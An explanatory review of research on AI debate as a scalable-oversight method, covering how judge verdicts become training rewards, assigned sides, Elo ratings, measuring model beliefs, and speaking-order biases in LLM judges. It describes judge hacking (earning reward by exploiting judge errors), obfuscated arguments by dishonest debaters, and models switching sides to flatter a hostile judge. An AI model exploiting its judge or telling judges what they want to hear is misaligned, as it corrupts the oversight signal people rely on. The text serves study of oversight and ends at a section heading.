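# Assigned positions in language model debate: effects on argument quality and on judge scores used as rewards

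## How debate produces a training signal

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which model wins. Researchers can use the verdict to choose an answer. They can also train the debaters by turning the verdict into a reward, the number that a training algorithm is designed to increase.

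This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, each response is given a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward often comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it comes from a model's judgment instead, which lets developers train on tasks that have no answer key. In both cases, when the judge wrongly favors a response, the training rewards that response.

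### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for tasks that people cannot judge reliably on their own. People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, such as a robot's backflip, and training on their judgments then works. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find. Irving et al. proposed rewarding a second system for finding the flaw, letting the first system reply, and continuing until the dispute narrows to a point that the judge can settle alone. They compared this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good but can watch two strong programs play on from there and count the score.

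In one version of debate, both players see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the player who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

One of their examples shows how a judge can check a claim it could not check alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether one number is prime. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob identifies it. Alice then splits that half, Bob again identifies a wrong count, and after about twenty rounds a single number remains. The judge tests it, and Alice loses. Her false total forces her to make another false statement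 at every step, and Bob only has to identify it.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to a practical (polynomial) number of steps can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If the same judge referees a debate between two perfect players, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it runs. They offered this only as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and a human judge is not an algorithm.

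Debates in ordinary language therefore rest on the proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both players is to be honest and convincing, and training a model to win also trains it to tell the truth. Irving and his co-authors regarded the claim as an empirical matter for each setting and listed ways it could fail. For example, a judge might stick with whatever answer they believed beforehand. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cites another difficulty, the problem of obfuscated arguments, from 2020 work by Barnes and Christiano. In an obfuscated argument, the debater with the wrong answer builds a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest opponent cannot find a short rebuttal.

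### One debate, from question to reward

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) published transcripts of this procedure in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not, so the judge knew less than they did. Other experiments use a less capable model as the judge. The two debaters' instructions differed only in the answer to defend. In each round, a debater could plan in a section hidden from the judge and the opponent, then write up to 150 words. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text of the story.

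One question was who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour. Debater A defended the answer in which she goes prospecting with him, they find no radioactivity and they have lunch. Debater B defended the one in which she joins him on a hike behind the college, where he teaches her about isotopes.

In the first round, A quoted Eddie's hopes of finding uranium and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches. B quoted a passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive, and said it took place on the hike. In the second round, A objected that this explanation comes later, over dinner, when Teena's mother asks what a radioisotope is. B, writing at the same time, could not yet see this objection and offered another passage of Eddie teaching. In the third round, A pressed the point about timing, and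 B answered the objection by arguing that Eddie's lessons run through the whole story and that one dinner conversation did not limit Teena's role as a learner. The human judge concluded that the talk of isotopes took place at dinner and chose A's answer, which was correct, with 85% confidence.

Khan and colleagues used verdicts like this to measure debaters. They also sampled up to 32 candidate arguments and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Neither procedure changes the debater itself. Training adds a step that, in its simplest form, would give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.

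In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale when they trained a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution in one role and criticised it in the other, and a smaller model that was not updated during training judged whether the solver had won. The judge gave eight separate verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, so six verdicts for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards add up to one, either role could gain only at the other's expense.

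That calculation did not use an answer key, so a wrong solution with six votes earned the same 0.75 as a right one. This makes judge hacking possible, where a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

### Turns, sides and consultancy

The Teena debate had simultaneous turns, so in each round both debaters wrote without seeing the other's argument for that round. In a debate with sequential turns, the second debater also sees the first one's argument from the current round. This makes the exchange more direct, but it gives the second debater the last word. Irving and his co-authors had anticipated this kind of advantage. Their remedies included simultaneous statements and holding the debate twice with the order reversed.

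Experiments also differ in who picks the sides. The experimenter can assign the model an answer to defend or let the model choose one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements. In what the paper calls open debate, only one debater chooses, and the opponent defends the remaining answer.

Consultancy is the one-sided protocol that researchers compare with debate. A single model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. On the Teena question, a lone consultant could have found convincing quotations for either answer, and nobody would have mentioned the dinner. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges answered correctly after 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Most wrong verdicts after consultancies (74%) occurred because the judge's questions failed to draw out key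 evidence that the consultant had a reason to withhold.

### Why experimenters assign sides

In the original proposal, the players choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Irving and his co-authors considered this a strength because the game then doesn't force anyone to lie. But they assigned the sides in their machine-learning experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One had to claim the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. Fixing the roles let the experiment test the premise that an honest player can beat any liar. If that premise holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a player that trains to win should end up honest. For human debaters,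 they advised assigning sides at random, since two people free to choose might both prefer to tell the truth.

Debates between language models use assigned sides for a more practical reason, to guarantee a disagreement. Without them, two copies of one model will often give the same answer to a question, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide.

Assigned positions also balance the answers that the judge hears defended. Arnesen and colleagues made their debaters argue for the right answer exactly half the time, to build untrustworthy behaviour into the experiment. The balance matters most in consultancy. If consultants nearly always defended the right answer, a judge who agreed with everything would score almost perfectly, and the experiment would not test whether the judge could detect a bad case. Khan and colleagues therefore ran consultancy on each question for both the correct and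 the incorrect answer.

The last reason is fairness between debaters. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a model that happened to get the easy ones would look more persuasive than it is.

### Win rate and Elo

The basic measure of persuasiveness is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer:

win rate = (questions on which the judge picks the debater's answer) / (all questions debated)

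Khan and colleagues had the debaters swap answers and averaged the two win rates, so that neither debater gained from being assigned answers that were easier to defend. Suppose a debater wins 75% of its debates with one set of answers and 35% after the swap. Its average is 55%, so it is slightly more persuasive than its opponent. Of the 25 points by which its first win rate exceeded 50%, 20 came from the answers it was assigned.

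Win rates depend on the opponent, which makes them awkward for comparing many debaters. Researchers therefore borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each debater gets a number, E1 for the first and E2 for the second, and the predicted probability that the first one wins is

p = 1/(1+10^((E2-E1)/400))

If a debater leads by 100 points, E2 − E1 is −100, and dividing by 400 gives −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so the formula predicts a win rate of about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere.

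A computer searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates come closest to the observed ones across all pairings. The fit is approximate. Khan and colleagues rated one version of the model Claude 2.1 at 79 points and another at zero, so the formula predicts that the stronger version will win 61% of the time. When the two versions debated each other, the stronger one won between 55% and 60% of the time, depending on which of three models judged.

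Researchers can also give one model two ratings, as if it were two players. Khan and colleagues gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used separate ratings for debates in which a model defended its own position and those in which it argued against it.

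### When the assigned side contradicts the model's own answer

When two copies of a model debate a question with two possible answers, one copy has to argue against the answer the model would give if asked directly. If they swap sides and debate again, the other copy has to do so instead, and averaging each copy's scores across the two debates hides any difference between its scores on the two sides. Training may not use such an average, because each debate produces its own reward.

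Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend an incorrect answer, even when explicitly told not to, and attributed this to earlier training that encouraged honesty. A concession tells the judge which answer is right, so it raises the judge's accuracy but makes the debate useless as a test. They advised other researchers to tune debaters for Elo rating instead of judge accuracy.

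Carro and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such experiments. Someone who defends a false statement is lying only if they think it false. A sincerely mistaken model might argue for the wrong answer as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one, and the premise about lies would then not help the judge. They therefore chose moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, and recorded which side each model took when asked directly. In the debates that followed, each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The models won more often when defending the side they had taken, but a second judge rated their arguments higher when they defended the opposite side. If that pattern holds in training, the reward for an argument depends partly on whether the assigned side matched the model's own answer. A single score does not show how much of the reward came from that match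 and how much from the argument itself.

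## What it means for a language model to hold a position

Researchers have to decide what counts as a model's own answer before they can test whether an assigned side matches it. Four things about the answer a model defends are easy to confuse: it may be false, it may be the opposite of the answer the model gives when asked directly, the model may have picked it because it seemed likely to win, or the experimenter may have assigned it.

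Carro and colleagues used a question about whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. If a model consistently answers no when asked directly, no is its measured position. If the same model has to persuade an arms dealer, it may prefer to argue for yes, which makes yes its chosen side. If the experimenter tells it to argue for yes, yes is its assigned side. In both cases the argument is belief-contrary, meaning that it goes against the measured position. An argument for no would be belief-consistent. The question has no answer key to show whether yes is false.

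### False answers and insincere arguments

Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether 1,001 is prime. It is not, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. A model that answers correctly argues against its own answer when it defends "prime". A model that wrongly answers "prime" is sincere when it defends that position, and argues against its own answer when it defends "not prime".

| | The model affirms the answer when asked | The model denies the answer when asked |
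|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | Sincere and correct | Insincere but correct |
| **The answer is false** | Sincere but mistaken | Insincere and wrong |

Debate experiments with an answer key usually sort arguments by whether the answer is true. The premise that lies are hard to defend also depends on whether the model believes the answer. If a model answers 90% of two-sided questions correctly, sorting by truth and sorting by belief give the same result on those questions and opposite results on the other 10%. They differ more often on harder questions, which are the ones debate is meant for. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy for the same reason. It first checks whether a model answers related questions consistently, and only then treats a statement that contradicts those answers as a possible lie.

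Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker who says something true while believing it false is lying (the top right cell). Turri (2021) argues that a lie has to be objectively false. On the subjective view, the speaker only has to believe it is false. Carro and colleagues adopt the subjective view and cite both Wiegmann (2023) and Turri for it, although Turri defends the opposite view. Their experiment depends on this choice, because if lying requires objective falsity, no argument about a moral dilemma without an agreed answer can be shown to be a lie.

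### Measuring a position

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question several times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt asked for a clear stance in at most 50 words and ruled out neutral answers. They took each model's most common answer to a question as its position.

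*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) points out that ruling out neutrality in a test can exaggerate a model's leanings. A model with almost no preference still has to pick a side, and if it picks the same one each time, the test records a firm position.

Asking the same question repeatedly also can't show whether the answer depends on the wording. Carro and colleagues therefore rephrased the scenarios and dropped every question on which any of the four models changed its answer, which left only 145 of the 300. This total doesn't show how unstable each model was. On average, a model could have changed its answer on anywhere from 13% of the questions, if no two models changed on the same one, to 52%, if all four changed on the same ones.

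*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' answers depend on wording. Every model it tested reversed its stance on at least one topic when asked the question in three different ways. Some models did this fairly rarely, but one from Mistral reversed its stance on 11 topics.

The filter makes the labels more reliable but also makes the sample less typical. All four models had settled answers to the questions that remain, and some of these questions are hardly dilemmas. One is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and another is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. Results from these questions may not hold for questions on which models have no settled answer.

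Carro and colleagues also reported a measure of how much the repeated answers varied, marginal action entropy, which they took from 2023 work by Scherrer and colleagues. There were three possible outcomes: either of the two stances, or a failure to take one. If p1, p2 and p3 are the shares of answers in each category, the entropy is

H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + p3 ln p3)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty category adds nothing. Six identical answers give zero. If five answers agree and one differs, the shares are 5/6 and 1/6, and the entropy is 0.152 + 0.299, or about 0.45. A split of four to two gives 0.64, and a split of three, two and one gives 1.01. The maximum, with two answers in each category, is ln 3, or about 1.10.

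The models' averages were far below even the five-to-one value: 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.012 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and 0.021 for o3. These figures are easier to interpret as counts of questions. GPT-4o's highest entropy on any question was 0.45, so it never did worse than five to one. Four such questions out of 145 give an average of 0.0124, which is the figure reported. GPT-4o must therefore have given six matching answers to each of the other 141. By the same arithmetic, Claude and Gemini each varied on three questions and o3 on five. (The paper's main text mentions five runs per question, but the values fit the six runs given in its appendix.)

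No whole number of five-to-one splits among all 300 questions would produce GPT-4o's average entropy, so the entropy figures cover only the questions that had already passed the paraphrase test. They don't show how steady the models were on the questions that failed.

Carro and colleagues also looked for consistency between questions. They grouped the scenarios into 34 categories by the moral norms in conflict and found that the models' priorities were stable within each category. For example, the models always put obeying the law above keeping a promise. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the researchers built the categories partly from the norms that the models' answers had favoured.

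### Choosing a side to win

A model that consistently answers no to a question may still argue for yes if yes seems more likely to win. To test this, Carro and colleagues told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, showed it the two stances and asked it which to defend. In one condition, the prompt described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's measured position. In their example, the model had put duty above retribution, and the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the judge's character.

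The models often switched sides when they saw the hostile persona and rarely did so without it. Carro and colleagues compared the two conditions with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores questions on which the model behaved the same way in both conditions. If b is the number of questions on which it switched only with the persona, and c the number on which it switched only without it, the test statistic is

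(b − c)²/(b + c)

Suppose a model switched on 40 questions only when it had the persona, and on 5 only when it didn't. The statistic would be 35²/45, or about 27, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 times. The actual results passed the same threshold (p < 0.0001) in both debate and consultancy. The p-value shows that the persona made a difference, but not how large it was.

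The effect of an opponent varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, which has no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Carro and colleagues describe the switching as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But the prompt told the models to win, and picking the side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that. The result mainly shows that the side a model chooses is a poor guide to its position when it knows something about its audience. This also affects open debate, where one debater picks its side, although Kenton and colleagues didn't mention a judge to persuade when they asked the debater to choose.

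The condition without a persona gives some support to the measurement. Its prompt was quite different from the original question and set winning as the goal, yet the models nearly always picked their measured positions. The positions may carry over from one task to another, or the models may have picked the side that was easier to defend, and that side may usually have matched the answer they gave when asked.

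### Stricter standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from a language model's behaviour alone. An economist can learn what a person believes by offering them bets, but a model can't collect the winnings and may not care about them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a marker of truth that helps determine what the model writes.

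They set four requirements, which a model can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that the marker is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. *Coherence* means that it treats rephrased sentences alike and respects logic, so a model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. *Uniformity* means that the same marker works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the marker, so if researchers flip it for "umbrellas keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about rain.

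Meeting one requirement is not enough, as this example shows. Researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. It did well on simple statements, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original examples.

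By these standards, Carro and colleagues tested only part of coherence. They used paraphrases to check whether the model held the same position when the wording changed, but they did not look for an internal marker or test whether the model relied on one. They could not test accuracy because moral dilemmas have no settled answers. They present this as Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for excluding contested claims from tests of belief, but the exclusion applies only to the accuracy test. Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answer. For example, a model that is sure the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should not also be sure it is odd, although nobody knows which is true.

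Models can meet these requirements to some extent. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four. Large models scored well on accuracy, and altering the marker reliably changed what they did, but their coherence was only moderate. The tests covered telling true statements from false ones, and a moral position may work differently inside a model.

### Holding a position under argument

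Debaters keep reading new arguments, so a position that survives rewording may still change during a debate. *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) asked 12 models whether they agreed with 19 statements on economic policy, then asked again after showing them arguments for or against each one. It counted a position as a true belief if the answer stayed the same and as a pretended one if the answer changed. By this measure, about 52% of left-leaning models' positions and about 42% of right-leaning models' positions were pretended.

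The result shows that many stated positions are easy to change, but the word "pretended" goes too far, since a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument was not pretending before. Kabir and colleagues also report consistency of 58% to 95%, but those figures measure whether a model's firm positions switch sides when it is given a political role. The researchers repeated the test while telling each model to respond as a left-leaning person and then as a right-leaning one. They counted a topic as consistent if the model took a firm position on it at least once and all its firm positions, with or without a role, were on the same side.

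Repeated sampling partly predicted which positions would change. Kabir and colleagues grouped each model's repeated answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. In comparisons between a position that changed and one that held, the one that changed had the higher entropy at best 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The low entropies in Carro and colleagues' experiment are therefore some evidence of firm positions, but not conclusive evidence.

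Rennard and colleagues found cases where repeated sampling gave no warning. They had models rate their agreement with statements, mostly on political and social questions, on a scale from −10 to 10. Two copies of the same model then debated each statement from assigned sides, and a third copy rated its agreement before and after reading the debate.

| Model | Spread of repeated ratings (standard deviation) | Average shift after paraphrasing | Average shift after reading the debate |
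|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 |
| Llama 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The smallest Llama model gave almost the same rating every time, and its ratings barely changed when the question was reworded, yet one debate moved its rating by nearly nine points on a 20-point scale. Repeating or paraphrasing the question would therefore have made its position look stable. Qwen2-72B's ratings varied more from one answer to the next but hardly moved after the debate. Carro and colleagues tested other models, so the shifts may not be the same size in theirs. But they measured positions before the debates, and a debater's answer may have changed by the third round.

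A model can also drift from a side it was assigned. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5 the roles of a Republican and a Democrat. During the conversation, both drifted toward the view the model expressed without a role, even when no copy without a role took part. Carro and colleagues told their debaters never to abandon their side, which prevents them from openly conceding but may not prevent them from defending it weakly.

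Answer length could also matter. Carro and colleagues measured positions with answers of up to 50 words, then asked for arguments of about 200. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models favoured in short decisions with those they put first in longer answers, and found only a weak correlation. They tested small models, and because they measured the ranking of values such as privacy and honesty, a model could change its reasons without changing sides. Even so, a short answer may not reliably predict what the model will stress when it has to argue.

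Readers may not notice when a model argues against its own position. Kabir and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether political statements were sincere or role-played. When left-leaning models wrote as right-leaning people, GPT-4o detected the role-play less than 9% of the time. It usually attributed the view in the text to the author.

### Belief or trained habit

A model may answer consistently only because training has taught it what to say. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to moral questions, so a model could learn to refuse every bribe in a test without having anything that deserves to be called a belief about bribery. Kabir and colleagues suspected that shallow positions are impressions of the appropriate answer that models pick up in training.

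Part of the disagreement is about how to define belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a behavioural definition, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently gives that answer when asked directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts this approach but warns that question-answering gives only limited evidence of belief, and that consistency there may not extend to other settings. A well-trained habit of answering counts as a belief on Schwitzgebel's definition, but Herrmann and Levinstein would want to know what produces the answers.

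For much of this research, the distinction doesn't matter. An experiment can compare arguments for and against a model's usual answer as long as that answer is stable enough to label. If judges favour arguments for the usual answer, training on their verdicts will reward those arguments, regardless of why the model gives that answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some evidence that models have stable dispositions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models.

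Researchers still have to check stability for each model and type of question. *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models passed its consistency checks more often. But *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) found that newer model versions were less consistent, and that giving models more time to reason helped only a little.

Claims about lying require more than a stable disposition, however. Carro and colleagues take their debate results as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But if a measured position is only a trained habit, a model that argues badly against it may be less practised at making that case. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their method of measuring beliefs is relatively weak.

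## The experiment that measured winning and argument quality separately

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Carro and colleagues scored the same models' arguments in two ways. One judge read whole debates and decided which answer was right, giving each model a win rate. A second judge compared the quality of individual arguments taken from those debates.

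### One question through the experiment

The same four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated the 145 questions left after the paraphrase test. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic.

The question about the scientist whose work may be used for mass destruction produced twelve debates in each format. The four models formed six pairs, and each pair debated the question twice, swapping answers in between. Each model took part in six of the twelve debates, three for each answer. If o3's measured position is no, for example, it argued for its own position in three debates and against it in the other three. The debaters were instructed to use both logic and persuasive rhetoric, to point out flaws in the opponent's case and to treat winning as the primary objective.

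The judge read each simultaneous debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time, which gave 24 verdicts per question. In a sequential debate, the second speaker's replies would not make sense if the arguments were reordered, so the researchers changed who spoke first instead, which gave 12 verdicts. In consultancy, each of the four models argued once for each answer and the judge questioned it twice before deciding, which gave eight more. The total was 44 verdicts per question, or 6,380 across all 145 questions.

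The judge's prompt required it to decide both which debater had made the more convincing case and which answer was right, and to name the right answer in its final verdict. *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*, a short public summary by Spinelli and Carro, describes a judge that evaluates argument quality, evidence and logical coherence. But on a question about helping to build a weapon, a judge following the printed prompt could reasonably answer no on moral grounds, even if the case for yes was better argued.

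The debaters' instructions also include a slot for a description of the judge's character, but the judge's own instructions do not. In the test of which side models chose, that slot held a persona hostile to the model's measured position. If the researchers filled it in for the debates too, the models were addressing a persona that the judge had not been given.

A model's score is the share of verdicts it wins. Suppose o3 and GPT-4o debate the scientist question in the simultaneous format. The judge gives four verdicts, two with o3 arguing for no and two with o3 arguing for yes. If the judge picks no both times o3 argues for no, and picks yes once when o3 argues for yes, o3 has won three of the four and scores 0.75, while GPT-4o scores 0.25. If the judge had picked no every time, each model would have won twice and scored 0.5, however well either had argued.

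### Which models won

Carro and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to these scores. The last column averages each model's win rates against its three opponents.

| Model | Elo, simultaneous debates | Elo, sequential debates | Average win rate, simultaneous debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 | 34% |

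In simultaneous debates, o3's rating was 199 points higher than Gemini's, which predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates. It won 80%. Against Claude, the ratings predict 64%, and o3 won 61%. Changing the format made little difference to the top two models, but GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates and Gemini did better in sequential ones, enough for them to swap the bottom two places in the ranking.

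Every model argued for each answer in half its debates, so these ratings don't measure the effect of belief. To measure it, Carro and colleagues rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for the answer the model believed and the other arguing against it. In the four verdicts above, the belief-consistent o3 won both of its verdicts and the belief-contrary o3 won one of two. Splitting all four models this way gave eight players, and the researchers fitted the ratings again.

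All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their measured positions, but the size of the gap depended on the format. In simultaneous debates, arguing for the measured position helped o3 and Claude substantially, while arguing against it hurt GPT-4o and Gemini most. In sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and very large for GPT-4o. Claude and o3 had almost the same rating in this format when they argued for their measured positions, but Claude finished far behind o3 overall because it did so much worse when it argued the other side.

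Carro and colleagues noticed that the strongest and the weakest model in their main ranking both had small gaps in sequential debates. They concluded that the gap does not simply shrink as a model becomes more persuasive. This is a reasonable reading of results from four models, and it rules out the idea that only poor debaters struggle to argue against themselves, but we can't infer much from it about stronger models.

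Consultancy, which has no opponent, showed the same pattern. Consultants persuaded the judge more often when they argued for their measured positions, whether they had chosen that side or been assigned it. The gap was largest for o3 and smaller for GPT-4o and Gemini. This nearly reverses the order of GPT-4o and o3 in sequential debates, so the size of the gap seems to depend on both the model and the protocol. In a debate, a belief-consistent argument may win because the opponent, often arguing against its own position, is weak, but a weak opponent can't explain the gap in consultancy.

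Spinelli and Carro's summary says that belief-consistent positions significantly increase persuasiveness, but the two significance tests the paper describes for persuasiveness both compare the models with each other. The first tested whether the win rate in each pairing differed from 50%, and it did in all six pairings in simultaneous debates and in five of six in sequential debates. The second compared the four models' ratings with what would be expected if every debate were a coin flip, and it gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Neither test measured whether a model's belief-consistent rating is reliably higher than its belief-contrary one. The evidence for that is the agreement across four models and three protocols. This is decent evidence, although all twelve comparisons used the same judge and the same questions.

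### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues also tested whether having the last word in a sequential debate affected the verdicts. Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, so a judge with no preference for speaking order would give the second speaker about 145 wins. The second speaker won far more than that in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, o3 and Gemini, the count was closer to 145.

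Carro and colleagues argue that the assignment of sides can't explain this, because each model argued for both answers and each opened at least once. But when the models swap both answers and speaking order for the return debate, the same answer goes first both times. Suppose o3 opens the first debate with the case for yes, and GPT-4o replies with the case for no. In the return debate, GPT-4o opens with the case for yes, and o3 replies with the case for no. If the judge thinks the answer is no, the second speaker wins both debates even if speaking order has no effect on the judge.

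Over 145 questions, this would cancel out if the judge's favoured answer came first about half the time, but not if, for example, the case for "yes" usually came first. Many of the moral questions ask whether to do something plainly wrong, such as taking a bribe, so "no" would then be both the more popular answer and the one argued second.

Other studies make it plausible that this kind of judge favors the side that speaks last. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge written debates between people on debate.org. They balanced the sample so that each side opened, closed, won and lost equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the side that spoke last in 816 of 1,284 verdicts, or 64%. GPT-4 also tended to favor the last speaker.

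A judge may also prefer the argument it reads second when that argument doesn't reply to the first. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), models judged appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Each model saw the same arguments in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model in the same line as Carro and colleagues' judge, chose the party presented second 59% of the time. Some other models favoured the party presented first, and several of the larger ones had no consistent preference. Reversing the order still changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the model.

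Human judges may instead favor the side that speaks first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one, with the real culprit's accuser speaking first in two and second in the other two. The stories differed a great deal in difficulty, so the gap could also have arisen because the two stories in which the accuser spoke first were easier to solve.

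Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. This is weaker evidence against a second-speaker advantage than it appears, because they randomised which answer came first. A bias toward the second speaker would therefore have favoured the correct answer about as often as the incorrect one.

Whatever its cause, the imbalance makes sequential debates a poor basis for comparing arguments, so the simultaneous results deserve more weight. The same team used only simultaneous debates in a later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), and gave the 2025 result as the reason.

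### How often the judge picked the same answer

Since the judge gave many verdicts on each question, Carro and colleagues could check whether its answer depended on who was arguing. For each question, they calculated the share of verdicts that went to the answer the judge picked more often. The lowest possible share is 50%, but a judge that flipped a coin would average above that, because a run of coin flips rarely splits exactly in half. The last column gives that average.

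| Protocol | Verdicts per question | Average share for the judge's more common answer | Coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% |

On a typical question in simultaneous debate, about 20 of the 24 verdicts went to the same answer, although each model spent half its debates on each side. Verdicts were least consistent in consultancy. A judge that believed every consultant would split its verdicts four to four, and one that ignored them all would be 100% consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was between the two, which suggests that it was easier to persuade when it heard only one side.

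The win rates suggest that Carro and colleagues go too far in describing the verdicts as only minimally affected by the debaters' identity or style. A judge that always picked the same answer to a question would give both models in every pairing a win rate of 50%, because each model defends that answer half the time. Since o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time, at least 30% of the verdicts in that pairing must have gone against the judge's usual answer. The minimums for the other five pairings are 19%, 13%, 11%, 6% and 6%, and the average of all six is about 14%. Overall, the judge went against its usual answer in 15.5% of verdicts. So the judge rarely changed its answer, and when it did, it was nearly always because the stronger model was arguing for the other side.

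The reason for the judge's consistency is less clear. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. But they didn't ask the judge for its own answers before the debates, and a judge with no prior view might also decide against bribery every time because the case against it is easier to make. Suttle and Lillis did include a condition without arguments, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its most common answer in about 90% of trials, so its answer was usually stable before it saw any arguments.

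This consistency also matters for the main result. If the judge's favoured answer usually matched the debaters' measured position, belief-consistent arguments would win more often even if they were no better.

### Comparing the arguments themselves

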